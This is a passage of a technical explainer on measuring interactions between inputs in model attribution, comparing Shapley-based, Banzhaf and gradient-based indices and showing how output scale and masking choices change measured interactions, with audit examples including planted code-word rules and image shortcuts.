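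*KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives the recursive axiom in an easily applied form. A pair's score is the Shapley value of the two inputs merged into one player, minus each input's Shapley value when the other is excluded. If we merge the prompt and the record, two players remain and both are needed, so the merged player's value is 1/2. With either the prompt or the record excluded, the assistant never reveals the address, so both subtracted values are 0 and the pair's score is 1/2.

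The index came from game theory and multicriteria decision making, where people combine several criteria into one judgment. Grabisch and colleagues complain that practitioners often assumed their criteria were independent because they had no suitable tool for measuring interactions. The index was meant to measure the interaction between two criteria by averaging it over the possible sets of other criteria.

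The Shapley interaction index doesn't satisfy efficiency, so its scores need not add up to the output. In the address example, the three Shapley values of 1/3 account for the whole score, and the three pairs add another 1.5, for a total of 2.5. The excess grows with the size of the group. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) calculates that when all *n* inputs are needed for a score of 1, the pairs alone sum to *n*/2, which is 5 for ten inputs. The pair scores are still valid averages, but they can't be read as shares of the output.

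Lundberg and colleagues use SHAP interaction values to make the scores add up to the total again. They split each pair's score equally between its two inputs and subtract those halves from the inputs' Shapley values. The remainder is each input's main effect. In the address example, each source has a main effect of 1/3 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/6. The three main effects of −1/6 and the three pair scores of 1/2 sum to 1.

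Separating interactions from individual effects can be informative. Fumagalli and colleagues explain a model's predicted price for a house in San Francisco. Shapley values give positive credit to both latitude and longitude. When the explanation also includes pairs of features, latitude's individual positive effect disappears and the credit goes to the combination, which locates the house in the city.

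But Dhamdhere and colleagues object that this subtraction can reverse the sign of an individual effect. Suppose each of three sources adds 1 to a score by itself, and all three together add another 9. Each source's Shapley value is 1 + 3 = 4, and each pair scores 4.5, split equally between its two sources. Each source's main effect is then 4 − 2.25 − 2.25 = −0.5, even though each source alone raises the score.

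### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues replace the recursive axiom with efficiency and an "interaction distribution" axiom. This axiom forbids passing the joint effect of a group down to smaller groups, with one exception: groups of the largest size in the explanation must absorb the effects of anything larger. In an explanation up to pairs, each single input keeps its own dividend:

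$$ST_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

The score for a pair is

$$ST_{ij} = \frac{2}{n} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{\delta_{ij}(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

The second formula in effect splits each larger coalition's dividend equally among the pairs inside it. The name refers to the Taylor series, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point plus a remainder. Here the single-input scores are the derivatives at the empty coalition, and the pair scores are the remainder.

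Shapley-Taylor gives each address source 0, since none of them does anything alone, and gives each pair 1/3. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/2 because it orders the sources differently. Shapley-Taylor puts all three sources in a random order and measures the interaction between the prompt and the record given whatever came before both. The question comes before both in a third of the orders. The Shapley interaction index treats the prompt and the record as one item in the ordering, so the question comes before them half the time.

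This makes the single-input scores easy to interpret, because each one is the effect of an input when everything else is masked, but the scores include nothing about any other context. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) illustrates this with a team of 11 people. Nobody can produce anything alone, but in a group of two or more, each person adds 1 to the output and each pair reduces it by 0.1 through poor cooperation. The whole team produces 11 − 5.5 = 5.5. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, which makes the pairs look helpful. If each pair instead reduces output by 0.2, the whole team produces nothing and every Shapley-Taylor score is 0, even though five of the same people would produce 3.

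### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues approach the problem as one of approximation. Faith-Shap takes the regression that KernelSHAP uses to find Shapley values and adds terms for groups. If ℓ is the largest group size allowed, it chooses the scores *E* that minimize

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \mu(S) \Big( v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; |T| \le \ell} E_T \Big)^2$$

The inner sum is the explanation's prediction for coalition *S*. The weights are the ones that produce Shapley values when ℓ = 1:

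$$\mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the regression must fit both exactly, which guarantees efficiency. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index from this kind of regression that satisfies all four group axioms. *TT-FSI* (2026) notes that the fit is perfect if no group larger than ℓ has a nonzero dividend.

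For the team of 11, Faith-Shap assigns 0.95 to each person and −0.091 to each pair, close to the rule's values of 1 per person and −0.1 per pair.

For the address rule, each pair gets 1/2 and each source gets −1/6, the same as the SHAP interaction values. The single terms are negative because of the fitting, even though no source ever lowers the true score. That score stays at 0 until all three sources are present and then jumps to 1, which a formula with only single and pair terms can't match exactly. The closest fit has pair terms large enough for the total to reach 1 when all three sources are present, and negative single terms to lower the fitted score when fewer are present.

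Individual Faith-Shap scores therefore have no simple interpretation. They are coefficients that have to be used together, and they change when the explanation includes larger groups of inputs. Each address source gets 1/3 when the explanation has single inputs only, −1/6 when it includes pairs and 0 when it also includes the group of three. Fumagalli and colleagues consider this dependence a disadvantage. They add that nobody has yet found an exact formula for the lower-order scores in terms of the model's discrete derivatives, the family of differences that includes δ.

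### The Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting power in the 1960s. Its extension to pairs gives every context the same weight:

$$B_{ij} = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-2}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \delta_{ij}(T)$$

The Banzhaf interaction index is the average second difference when each of the other inputs is independently kept with probability 1/2. The Shapley interaction index instead gives the same total weight to each context size. With three sources, there is only one input outside each pair, so the two indices agree and each address pair gets 1/2. The Banzhaf value of a single source is 1/4, since the other two are both present in one of four contexts.

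The Banzhaf index also lacks efficiency, even for single sources, whose three values sum to 3/4 instead of 1. But it does have 2-efficiency, which means that if two inputs are merged, the merged input's value is the sum of the two original values. This matters to auditors, who often have to decide whether two passages or documents count as one source. Merging the prompt and the record produces a source with a Banzhaf value of 1/2, the sum of their separate values (1/4 + 1/4). The same merger reduces their combined Shapley value from 2/3 to 1/2.

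This index also has a regression-based version, the faithful Banzhaf index. It minimizes the same squared error as Faith-Shap but weights every coalition equally, including the empty and full ones. Grabisch and colleagues derived the formula for groups of any size, and Tsai and colleagues later characterized the index by its axioms. For the address rule, each pair gets 1/2, each source gets −1/4, and the constant is 1/8.

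### One rule, four explanations

The following table lists the four explanations. The last column shows the scores obtained by adding up the terms that apply when zero, one, two or three sources are present. The true scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1.

| Explanation up to pairs | Constant | Each source | Each pair | Sum with 0, 1, 2, 3 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with Shapley interaction index | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0, 1/3, 7/6, 5/2 |
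| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0, 0, 1/3, 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 0, −1/6, 1/6, 1 |
| Faithful Banzhaf | 1/8 | −1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8, −1/8, 1/8, 7/8 |

An auditor who used the Shapley interaction index would learn that every pair of sources interacts, with an average strength of 1/2. The auditor couldn't tell from this how often the assistant would reveal the address with one source removed. Adding the index's terms to estimate that rate gives impossible scores such as 7/6, because the index isn't designed for this.

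With Shapley-Taylor, the auditor would correctly conclude that the sources have an effect only in combination. But the auditor could easily take the score of 1/3 for each pair to mean that two sources are sometimes enough to reveal the address, when they never are.

Faith-Shap comes closer to the true scores of the pairs and is exact for the full prompt. However, the auditor might wrongly read −1/6 as evidence that each source makes disclosure less likely, and conclude that the retrieved record was acting as a safeguard. The faithful Banzhaf scores could mislead the auditor in the same way. They have the best overall fit of the four, with an error of at most 1/8 on any coalition, but they are not exact for the full prompt, which is the case the auditor was asked to explain.

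The agreement on 1/2 for each pair is a coincidence of having three sources. If four sources were all required, each pair would get 1/3 from the Shapley interaction index, 3/10 from Faith-Shap, 1/4 from either Banzhaf index and 1/6 from Shapley-Taylor.

None of these lists shows that all three sources are necessary. Suppose a different assistant reveals the address whenever at least two of the sources are present. Shapley-Taylor still gives each source 0 and each pair 1/3, even though removing one source from the full prompt prevents disclosure by the original assistant but not by the new one.

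The other indices give different values for these two rules, but the values describe the new rule badly. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap both give 1/3 to each source and 0 to each pair, as if the sources' effects added up. An auditor using these values would expect removing one source to reduce the score to 2/3, but it would stay at 1. The faithful Banzhaf index also gives each pair 0. Dividends make the difference between the rules obvious, because the new rule has a dividend of 1 for each pair and −2 for the group of three.

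Dhamdhere and colleagues use majority rules like this one to argue for Shapley-Taylor, since it seems wrong to find no pairwise interaction in a rule that depends on having two inputs. Tsai and colleagues use the team of 11 to argue for Faith-Shap. Both examples are sound, but each was chosen to expose a weakness in a rival index, so neither shows that one index is better in general. Sarpong and Commey argue that, for attribution methods in general, asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct often amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

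With only three sources, an auditor doesn't have to choose between indices, because eight coalition scores are enough to calculate all the dividends. If the explanation is extended to groups of three, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both reproduce those dividends exactly. With dozens of sources, a pairwise summary may be the only practical option, and software usually has to estimate even that from a sample of coalitions. The auditor can then check the summary by comparing its predictions with the model's actual scores on some coalitions. In the address example, Faith-Shap predicts 1/6 for two sources and the model gives 0. A gap that isn't due to sampling error means some larger group has an effect of its own.

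### Integrated Hessians

The indices so far only use scores with each input fully present or fully masked. Integrated gradients also uses the values in between, and Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extend it to pairs. An integrated-gradients attribution is itself a function of the input, so they apply the method a second time, to ask how much input *j* contributed to the attribution of input *i*. For two different inputs and a baseline *x*′, this gives

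$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

Integrated Hessians takes its name from the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. The method's entries, including one for each input with itself, sum to the change in output from the baseline.

The main advantage of Integrated Hessians is speed when there are many inputs. Janizek and colleagues timed several methods on 1,000 samples. With 500 input features, they estimated that a rough sampling version of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians scaled much better because graphics processors can calculate the derivatives in parallel. However, the method requires a smooth model. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive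 ones alone, and its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Janizek and colleagues swap ReLU for a smooth approximation, without retraining the network.

The sentence "this movie was not bad" illustrates what the method can add. A transformer that correctly classified it as positive had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network that misclassified it had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

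Unlike the other indices in this section, Integrated Hessians wrongly treats part of a pure two-way interaction as individual effects. The output of the earlier product *xy* at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), is entirely interaction, so both main effects should be zero. The second derivative is 1, so Γ for *x* and *y* is the integral of αβ, or 1/4. Counting it in both directions gives the pair 1/2. The other half goes to the main effects, 1/4 each. For a product of three inputs, which has the same coalition scores as the address rule, each pair gets 2/9 and each input gets 1/9.

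Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, found this leakage in a small transformer that adds integers. Integrated Hessians assigned an individual effect to a minus sign, even though a minus sign affects a sum only when a number follows it. Their remedy is to keep input *i* present, add the other inputs in all possible orders, and measure how the attribution of *i* changes. The attribution of *i* when all other inputs are masked counts as its individual effect, and the rest counts as interaction. This works with any attribution method. With Shapley values, the effect of *j* on the attribution of *i* and the effect of *i* on the attribution of *j* add up to the pair's Shapley-Taylor score.

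When the starting method uses gradients, the influence of *y* on the attribution of *x* can differ from the influence of *x* on the attribution of *y*. For the interaction *xy*², the version based on integrated gradients gives one-third to the first and two-thirds to the second. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) also divides dividends unequally, according to how the joint effect builds up as the inputs move from their old values to their new ones. On a dataset of German credit applications, this ranked the features differently from an equal split in 12.3% of cases. The coalition scores are the same under either division, so the unequal shares depend on how the model behaves at intermediate values. For a source that is either in the prompt or not, such as a retrieved document, those values may not correspond to any input the model could receive.

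## How output scale and masking change a measured interaction

Every interaction index is computed from coalition scores, which depend on the output scale and the masking method. Changing either can create a measured interaction, remove one or reverse its sign.

### One model on three scales

Suppose a model gives a bad answer with probability

$$p = \sigma(-4 + 3a + 3b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

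Here *a* is 1 if the photograph is present and 0 if a mask replaces it, and *b* works the same way for the question. The sigmoid function σ converts the log-odds in brackets, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), into the probability *p*. Each input adds 3 to the log-odds whether or not the other is present.

The log-odds are −4 with neither input, −1 with either one alone and 2 with both, so the second difference is 2 + 1 + 1 − 4 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.018, 0.269, 0.269 and 0.881, and their second difference is about 0.36. The two second differences differ because the sigmoid curve is nearly flat close to 0 and 1 and steep in the middle. Adding one input raises the probability by 0.25, and then adding the other, which starts from a steeper part of the curve, raises it by 0.61.

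The interaction also depends on the starting level. If we replace −4 with −1, the probabilities become 0.269, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.993, and the interaction is −0.50. If we replace it with −3, the interaction is exactly zero. An auditor working in probabilities would report a synergy for the model that starts at −4, a redundancy at −1 and no interaction at −3, even though all three models combine their inputs in the same way.

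Work on language models also commonly uses log-probability, ln *p*. On this scale, "no interaction" means each input multiplies the probability by a fixed factor. In the first example, adding one input multiplies the probability by about 15, but adding the second multiplies it by only 3.3, so the interaction is −1.52, a redundancy.

The next table compares the scales on four illustrative models. The second model is a classifier that must name both a digit in an image and a code in a text. It gets each part right with probability 0.99 if its source is present and 0.01 if not, independently of the other part. The last model detects mismatches between photographs and captions, like the earlier cat-and-dog example, but with less extreme scores.

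| Model | Neither, one, both | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence adds up in log-odds | 0.018, 0.269, 0.881 | +0.36 | −1.52 | 0 |
| Two independent parts must both be right | 0.0001, 0.0099, 0.9801 | +0.96 | 0 | +3.90 |
| The moldy dish | 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 | +0.75 | +1.50 | +3.65 |
| Mismatch detector | 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 | −1.80 | −5.89 | −11.78 |

The interaction has the same sign on all three scales for the dish and the mismatch detector, but for the other two, whether there is an interaction depends on the scale.

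### Which interactions a change of scale can remove

Psychologists and epidemiologists faced this problem long before researchers tried to explain neural networks. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that a response probability is interesting only to the extent that it reflects something underlying, such as memory, so a researcher has to specify how the two are related. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrated the point with a 100 km drive, on which driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes at a starting speed of 40 km/h but only about 14 minutes at 60 km/h.

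An interaction is removable if some change of scale makes the effects add up. The change must be monotone, meaning that it keeps all the scores in the same order. With two inputs, it is easy to see when this is possible. If *g* is a scale on which the effects add up, then

$$g(\text{both}) - g(\text{text only}) = g(\text{image only}) - g(\text{neither})$$

The left side is the image's effect with the text present, and the right side is its effect without the text. Since *g* keeps the order of the scores, the two sides can be equal only if the image moves the original score in the same direction in both cases. The same must hold for the text. If both conditions hold and no effect is zero, a suitable *g* always exists. For the dish, *g* can map 0.05 to 0, 0.10 to 1 and 0.90 to 2.

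No monotone change of output scale can remove an interaction in which one input reverses the direction of another's effect. In the mismatch detector, a dog photograph raises the score beside the caption "cat" and lowers it beside the caption "dog", and these effects stay opposite on every monotone scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a study of how genes and environments interact, gives exclusive-or as its simple example of an interaction that survives every such scale. In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) describe a medical case in which one type of hormone replacement therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight (a relative risk of 1.54) and a lower risk in obese women (0.67).

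Exact AND and OR rules fall in between. If the photograph has no effect without the question and a large effect with it, no monotone scale can make the two effects equal. But if the first effect were even slightly positive, the interaction would be removable. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases borderline. They warn that small effects are hard to detect when scores are near the top or bottom of a scale, so a researcher can easily mistake a small effect for none. An auditor could make the same mistake with language-model probabilities, many of which are near 0 or 1.

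Researchers often overlook the distinction between removable and nonremovable interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues reviewed 66 significant two-by-two interactions published in one psychology journal in 2008 and classed only four as nonremovable. When they gave 100 students and academics a removable interaction to interpret, only four recognized it as removable.

Epidemiologists usually choose between an additive scale, which compares differences in risk, and a multiplicative scale, which compares ratios. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a lung cancer study in which the relative risk, compared with people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, was 21.7 for smoking alone, 10.2 for asbestos alone and 43.1 for both. If the effects added up, the risk for both would be 21.7 + 10.2 − 1 = 30.9, and if they multiplied, it would be about 221. The point estimates therefore show synergy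 on the additive scale and antagonism on the multiplicative scale, though only the antagonism was statistically significant.

This pattern is common because the interaction on one scale limits what it can be on the other. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that, when no effect reverses direction, risks that combine multiplicatively are always superadditive, and risks that combine additively are always submultiplicative. For the same reason, the first model in the table has a positive interaction in probability and a negative one in log-probability.

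A mixture of positive and negative interactions can be an artifact of scale. *The geometry of G × E* proves that if effects add up on one scale, a monotone convex transformation, whose curve only gets steeper, can create interactions in only one direction relative to the main effects. The sigmoid can create interactions in both directions because it gets steeper up to 0.5 and then flattens. An auditor who finds synergies at low probabilities and redundancies at high ones could therefore be looking at simple addition in log-odds.

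### Choosing a scale

The best scale depends on what the auditor wants to know. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) cites a 2007 reporting guideline for observational studies, which described a consensus that absolute risks are better suited to public-health and clinical decisions. Absolute risks show how many people an intervention would help. The researchers in the asbestos study wanted to know whether exposed workers needed a special program to stop smoking. Because the data fitted the additive model, Berrington de González and Cox conclude that such a program was unnecessary. That conclusion seems a little strong, since the confidence interval for the joint risk ran from 20.1 to 88.6, but the additive scale suited the question.

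For the same reason, an auditor who has to decide whether to filter an input should use probabilities. In the sigmoid example, removing the photograph reduces bad answers from 88 to 27 per 100 replies. The auditor could not work this out from a log-odds interaction of zero without also knowing the starting level.

Log-odds are more useful for studying how a model combines evidence. Many classifiers add up evidence and then pass the total through a sigmoid, or a softmax when there are several options. Taking log-odds undoes a final sigmoid exactly. An auditor usually knows the last step of a network, whereas Loftus had to guess how memory maps onto recall. The earlier layers may still be far from additive, so a nonzero log-odds interaction does not identify the mechanism behind it.

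The log-odds scale also magnifies small changes near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts about as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.91, although the first may not matter in practice. Estimates are also less precise relative to their size. If an auditor samples 100 replies per cell for the dish, the standard error is about 0.06 on the probability interaction of 0.75 and about 0.74 on the log-odds interaction of 3.65. If none of the 100 replies in a cell gives the bad advice, the log-odds are minus infinity, and the auditor has to impose a floor, which affects the result.

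An interaction can be real even if a change of scale removes it. The scale that removes the dish interaction treats a rise from 0.05 to 0.10 as equal to a rise from 0.10 to 0.90, and it is hard to think of a reason to use such a scale. Berrington de González and Cox treat interpretability as the overriding concern and warn that accepting only reversals would miss important findings. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends log-odds as the default for outcomes between 0 and 1, with results on a second scale when the right one is uncertain. Auditors could do the same and also publish the four probabilities, so that anyone can calculate the interaction on another scale.

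### Scoring free text

A classifier outputs a probability for each option, but a chatbot's reply has no single obvious score. One approach is to score a particular token (a word or piece of a word) in the reply, but this still leaves a choice of scale. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) attributed the same token to the prompt tokens using its logit (the raw score before softmax), its log-probability and its probability. The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62. So the scale changes even single-source attributions, at least for the gradient-based kind the paper tested.

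*ContextCite* (2024) takes the model's whole original reply and calculates the probability that the model would generate exactly those words with parts of the context missing. This is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens, so it falls very quickly with length. If masking a document lowers every token's probability from 0.9 to 0.8, the probability of a 100-token reply falls by a factor of about 130,000. In practice, people therefore have to use logarithms, which means measuring interactions on a multiplicative scale. Exact wording is also a poor proxy for behavior. If the model gives the same dangerous advice in other words, the score falls even though the behavior is the same.

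Another option is to have a language model judge the content. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for crediting the sources behind search answers, uses a model to split the answer into key points and rate how well each source supports each one. An earlier version compared token embeddings (numerical representations of words), but these could not distinguish similar wording from relevant meaning.

However, MaxShapley's value for a set of sources is the rating of the best source in the set, which makes synergy impossible. If two sources have ratings *u* and *w*, their second difference is

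$$\max(u, w) - u - w = -\min(u, w) \leq 0$$

Suppose one document says where a person works and another gives the workplace's address. An answer that states the person's work address needs both documents, yet this formula can only show redundancy or no interaction. The formula is reasonable for sharing payments among publishers, but an auditor looking for joint causes should let the judge see the documents together or score what the model does when each is missing.

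For most audits, the simplest score is probably the share of bad replies, counted by a judge that uses the same definition of "bad" for every coalition. This score requires many model runs and depends on the judge's accuracy, but it measures how often something the auditor cares about happens.

The choice of score can also bias tests of attribution methods. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two standard tests. One removes the parts of the context with the highest attributions and measures the drop in log-probability, and the other checks whether the attributions predict the relative effects of different removals. In both tests, a method that uses the same scale as the test may have an advantage.

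### An audit with planted word rules

The table of three scales used invented models. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tests the effect of scale on real models whose reasons were known. It audits decision models, which read a text and a question and return probabilities for a fixed list of answers in a single pass, without writing any text. Companies use them for tasks such as message routing and triage. The faster models answer in tens of milliseconds, so scoring 512 coalitions takes a few seconds.

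Delaunay gave the model a routine medical note and asked how urgently the patient needed care. The question also contained a planted rule, which told the model to answer "immediate" if the note contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Of the suite's 86 cases, 16 require either of two words (OR), 12 require any one of three words, and 16 require both of two words (AND). The rest use a single word, sometimes with variations in capital letters or a decoy word. Delaunay presented each case as a multiple-choice question and as a yes-or-no question.

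The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, followed the rule 33.7% of the time. Four larger models followed it in 88.4% to 96.5% of evaluations. The attribution tests used four of the five models and only evaluations in which the model had followed the rule. Excluding the other evaluations is sensible because the planted words would not be the true cause in them.

The first test was whether single-source methods ranked the code words highest. A precision of 1 means that the top-ranked words were exactly the code words in every evaluation.

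| Rule | Evaluations | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 28 | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Any of three words | 28 | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Both of two words | 26 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.981 |

Leave-one-out did badly on the OR rules because removing one code word hardly changes the answer while another remains. With two words, the probability stayed between 0.97 and 0.999. KernelSHAP also tests coalitions in which the other code words are missing, and it found every code word under both OR rules. Changing the scale made almost no difference to this test.

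These rankings cannot show whether a rule is AND or OR because KernelSHAP splits the credit equally in both cases, so Delaunay calculated pairwise interactions. To recover a rule, a method had to identify the right pairs of words and give them the right sign, negative for OR and positive for AND. The table compares the Shapley interaction index with a single second difference, calculated with all the other words present.

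| Rule | Index, probability | Index, log-odds | Single difference, probability | Single difference, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 82.1% | 100% | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Any of three words | 57.1% | 89.3% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Both of two words | 100% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |

Log-odds did much better than probabilities on the OR rules. Delaunay attributes this to saturation, meaning that once one code word has pushed the probability close to 1, further evidence barely changes it. In one of the paper's examples, removing a clinical warning sign lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. With three words, the index computed from probabilities usually had the right signs but often picked the wrong pairs.

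Probabilities did slightly better than log-odds on the AND rule. When a code word is missing, the probability is close to 0, where log-odds magnify small fluctuations. An auditor does not know in advance which kind of rule applies, so these results favor calculating both measures.

For the three-word rule, the choice of context mattered far more than the choice of scale. The single second difference failed on every scale used because the third code word remains when the auditor removes the other two, so the model answers "immediate" in all four cells.

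The perfect score for log-odds on the two-word OR rule also needs careful interpretation. If the two words' evidence added up in log-odds, the interaction would be zero, so the negative sign means that the second word added less than the first. But Delaunay capped probabilities at 0.9999. If the first word raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.98, it adds about 8.5 to the log-odds, and the second can then add at most 5.3. The sign is then negative whatever the model does with the second word. It correctly shows that either word is enough, but it is weak evidence of how the network combines them.

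The samples are small, so a single evaluation changes the result on the OR rules by 3.6 percentage points, and the gap between 100% and 92% on the AND rule is only two evaluations. The evaluations also share templates and models, so they are not fully independent. Log-odds has a larger advantage on the three-word rule, at nine of 28 evaluations.

The search for pairs was also easier than it would be in a real audit. To limit model runs to 64, Delaunay looked for pairs only among words that a single-source method had ranked highly, at most six per note. This did little harm here because KernelSHAP had found the code words, but it would miss any pair whose words score low individually. An exclusive-or rule would have tested this, but the suite doesn't include one.

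In a separate test on ordinary inputs, Delaunay measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell after removing the highest-ranked words. The log-odds version of KernelSHAP was significantly better when the fall was measured in log-odds, but there was no significant difference when it was measured in probabilities. One would expect this kind of advantage when a method and its test use the same scale.

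### Choosing what replaces a missing input

Masking can change an interaction just as much as the scale does. Take the product *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ at the point (1, 1), and let masking replace the inputs with *m*₁ and *m*₂. The second difference is

$$1 - m_1 - m_2 + m_1 m_2 = (1 - m_1)(1 - m_2)$$

The same model has an interaction of 1 when masking replaces both inputs with zero. If masking replaces each input with its average instead, and both averages are 0.5, the interaction is 0.25. If the replacement for either input equals its real value, the interaction is zero.

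Masks for images include blank areas, average colors and blurring. Blurring can leave colors and rough shapes in place, so some of the photograph's effect may remain in the cells meant to lack it. In the product above, a mask that keeps half of each input would reduce the interaction from 1 to 0.25. A blank area, such as a black rectangle, removes more but adds edges and a color of its own.

*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) tested both problems by masking random parts of inputs and checking whether the network's original patterns disappeared and whether new ones appeared. Zeros, averages and blurring all scored badly, and the paper's own method scored best. Replacements drawn to fit the rest of the input did better than some of the first three, but they can make correlated inputs appear to interact even in a linear model, as explained earlier.

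To mask words in a text, one can delete them or replace them with a placeholder. Deletion closes the gap and leaves ordinary words, although the result may be ungrammatical. A placeholder such as "[MASK]" keeps the remaining words in position, but most chatbots were not trained to treat it as a blank. Delaunay compared the two methods on 100 inputs. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, deleting random words lowered the probability of the model's answer by 0.195 on average, and replacing random words with the placeholder lowered it by 0.297. Since the words were random in both cases, the difference suggests that the placeholder itself contributed to the drop. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids fixed placeholders by letting the missing token take any value in the vocabulary.

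Unnatural inputs can create an interaction out of nothing. Suppose a photograph and a question each add a fixed amount to the rate of bad answers. With an ordinary photograph and an ordinary question as replacements, the rates are 0.05 for neither original input, 0.35 for the original photograph only, 0.60 for the original question only and 0.90 for both. The interaction is zero. Now the auditor uses a blank image as the mask instead. The model replies that it cannot see any food, and the rate for the question only falls from 0.60 to 0.05. The interaction becomes

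$$0.90 - 0.35 - 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.55$$

An auditor would report a strong synergy between the photograph and the question, when in fact the blank image had triggered a separate response. The measurement correctly describes what happens when someone sends a blank image, but not how the model combines real photographs with real questions.

Training data may not determine what the model does with masked inputs. Sarpong and Commey point out that if two inputs are always equal in the data, masking only one creates a case that never occurs there. For example, if the inputs are always both 0 or both 1, then *x*₁*x*₂, the average of the two inputs, and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂ all fit the data equally well, but their interactions are 1, 0 and −1. A network's measured interaction therefore depends on how it behaves on inputs that are absent from the training data.

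This problem is often smaller for whole input sources than for words or image patches, because a prompt without a particular retrieved document is still an ordinary prompt. But removing a photograph can change what the question means, so an auditor might prefer to replace an input with a realistic alternative. For the moldy dish, the auditor could replace the photograph with one of fresh food and the question with a request to describe the dish. This would compare the real inputs with harmless versions.

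### Generated replacements

Finding realistic alternatives by hand is slow. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating them automatically with a method called Counterfactual Modality Attribution. A counterfactual here is an edited input that changes the model's prediction.

The method uses two diffusion models, which generate realistic data by gradually removing noise. One proposes edits to the image, and the other proposes replacement lines or sentences for the text. The classifier scores the candidates, and the search favors those that make the original prediction less likely. The search accepts an edited image-text pair if the prediction changes and stays changed when the image model adds noise to the edited image and reconstructs it several times. Among the accepted pairs, it favors those close to the original.

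The method then scores the usual four coalitions by the log-odds of the original prediction, using the edited image and text as masks. From these scores it calculates the effect of the image, the effect of the text and their interaction, and averages each over several edited pairs. It needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it also works on commercial models that provide them.

The main test used images of colored handwritten digits, each paired with a text record containing a number. One classifier had to name the digit in the image and another the number in the text, so the researchers knew which modality mattered. On 100 inputs per classifier, the method always identified the right one. It attributed 87.7% of the total effect to the image in the first classifier and 88.5% to the text in the second. KernelSHAP identified the right modality in 99.7% of cases for the first classifier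 but only 40% for the second. InterSHAP, an earlier method that also separates interactions, always identified the right modality too.

The second test used planted shortcuts. In a collection of chest X-rays with written reports, the researchers added a hospital marker to some of the images labeled abnormal and trained a classifier, which learned to rely on the marker. The image accounted for 18.8% of the total effect without the marker and 77.7% with it. The method flagged inputs whose attributions looked unusual. At the chosen threshold, it caught every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts planted in the digit data, with no false alarms. The tests were small, with at most 15 inputs in each group.

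InterSHAP again separated shortcut cases from ordinary ones about as well as generating counterfactuals did, but the counterfactuals were clearly better at showing where the shortcut was. On the X-rays, the overlap between the edited area and the marker was 0.84, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.15 for the next-best method. An auditor can look at the edited X-ray and see that removing the marker changes the diagnosis, which is much more useful than a percentage for the whole image.

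The evidence for the interaction term is weaker. Both digit classifiers needed only one modality, so the true interaction was presumably close to zero, and the method reported 7.3% and 6.7%. Hasić and colleagues do not report testing whether the method can recover a large interaction that they planted. They tried a commercial model on 47 dermatology cases, where the measured interaction made up 28.4% to 38.3% of the total effect, depending on the length of the written description, but nobody knows the correct figure for those cases. The percentages also use absolute values, so they do not show whether the inputs reinforced or replaced each other.

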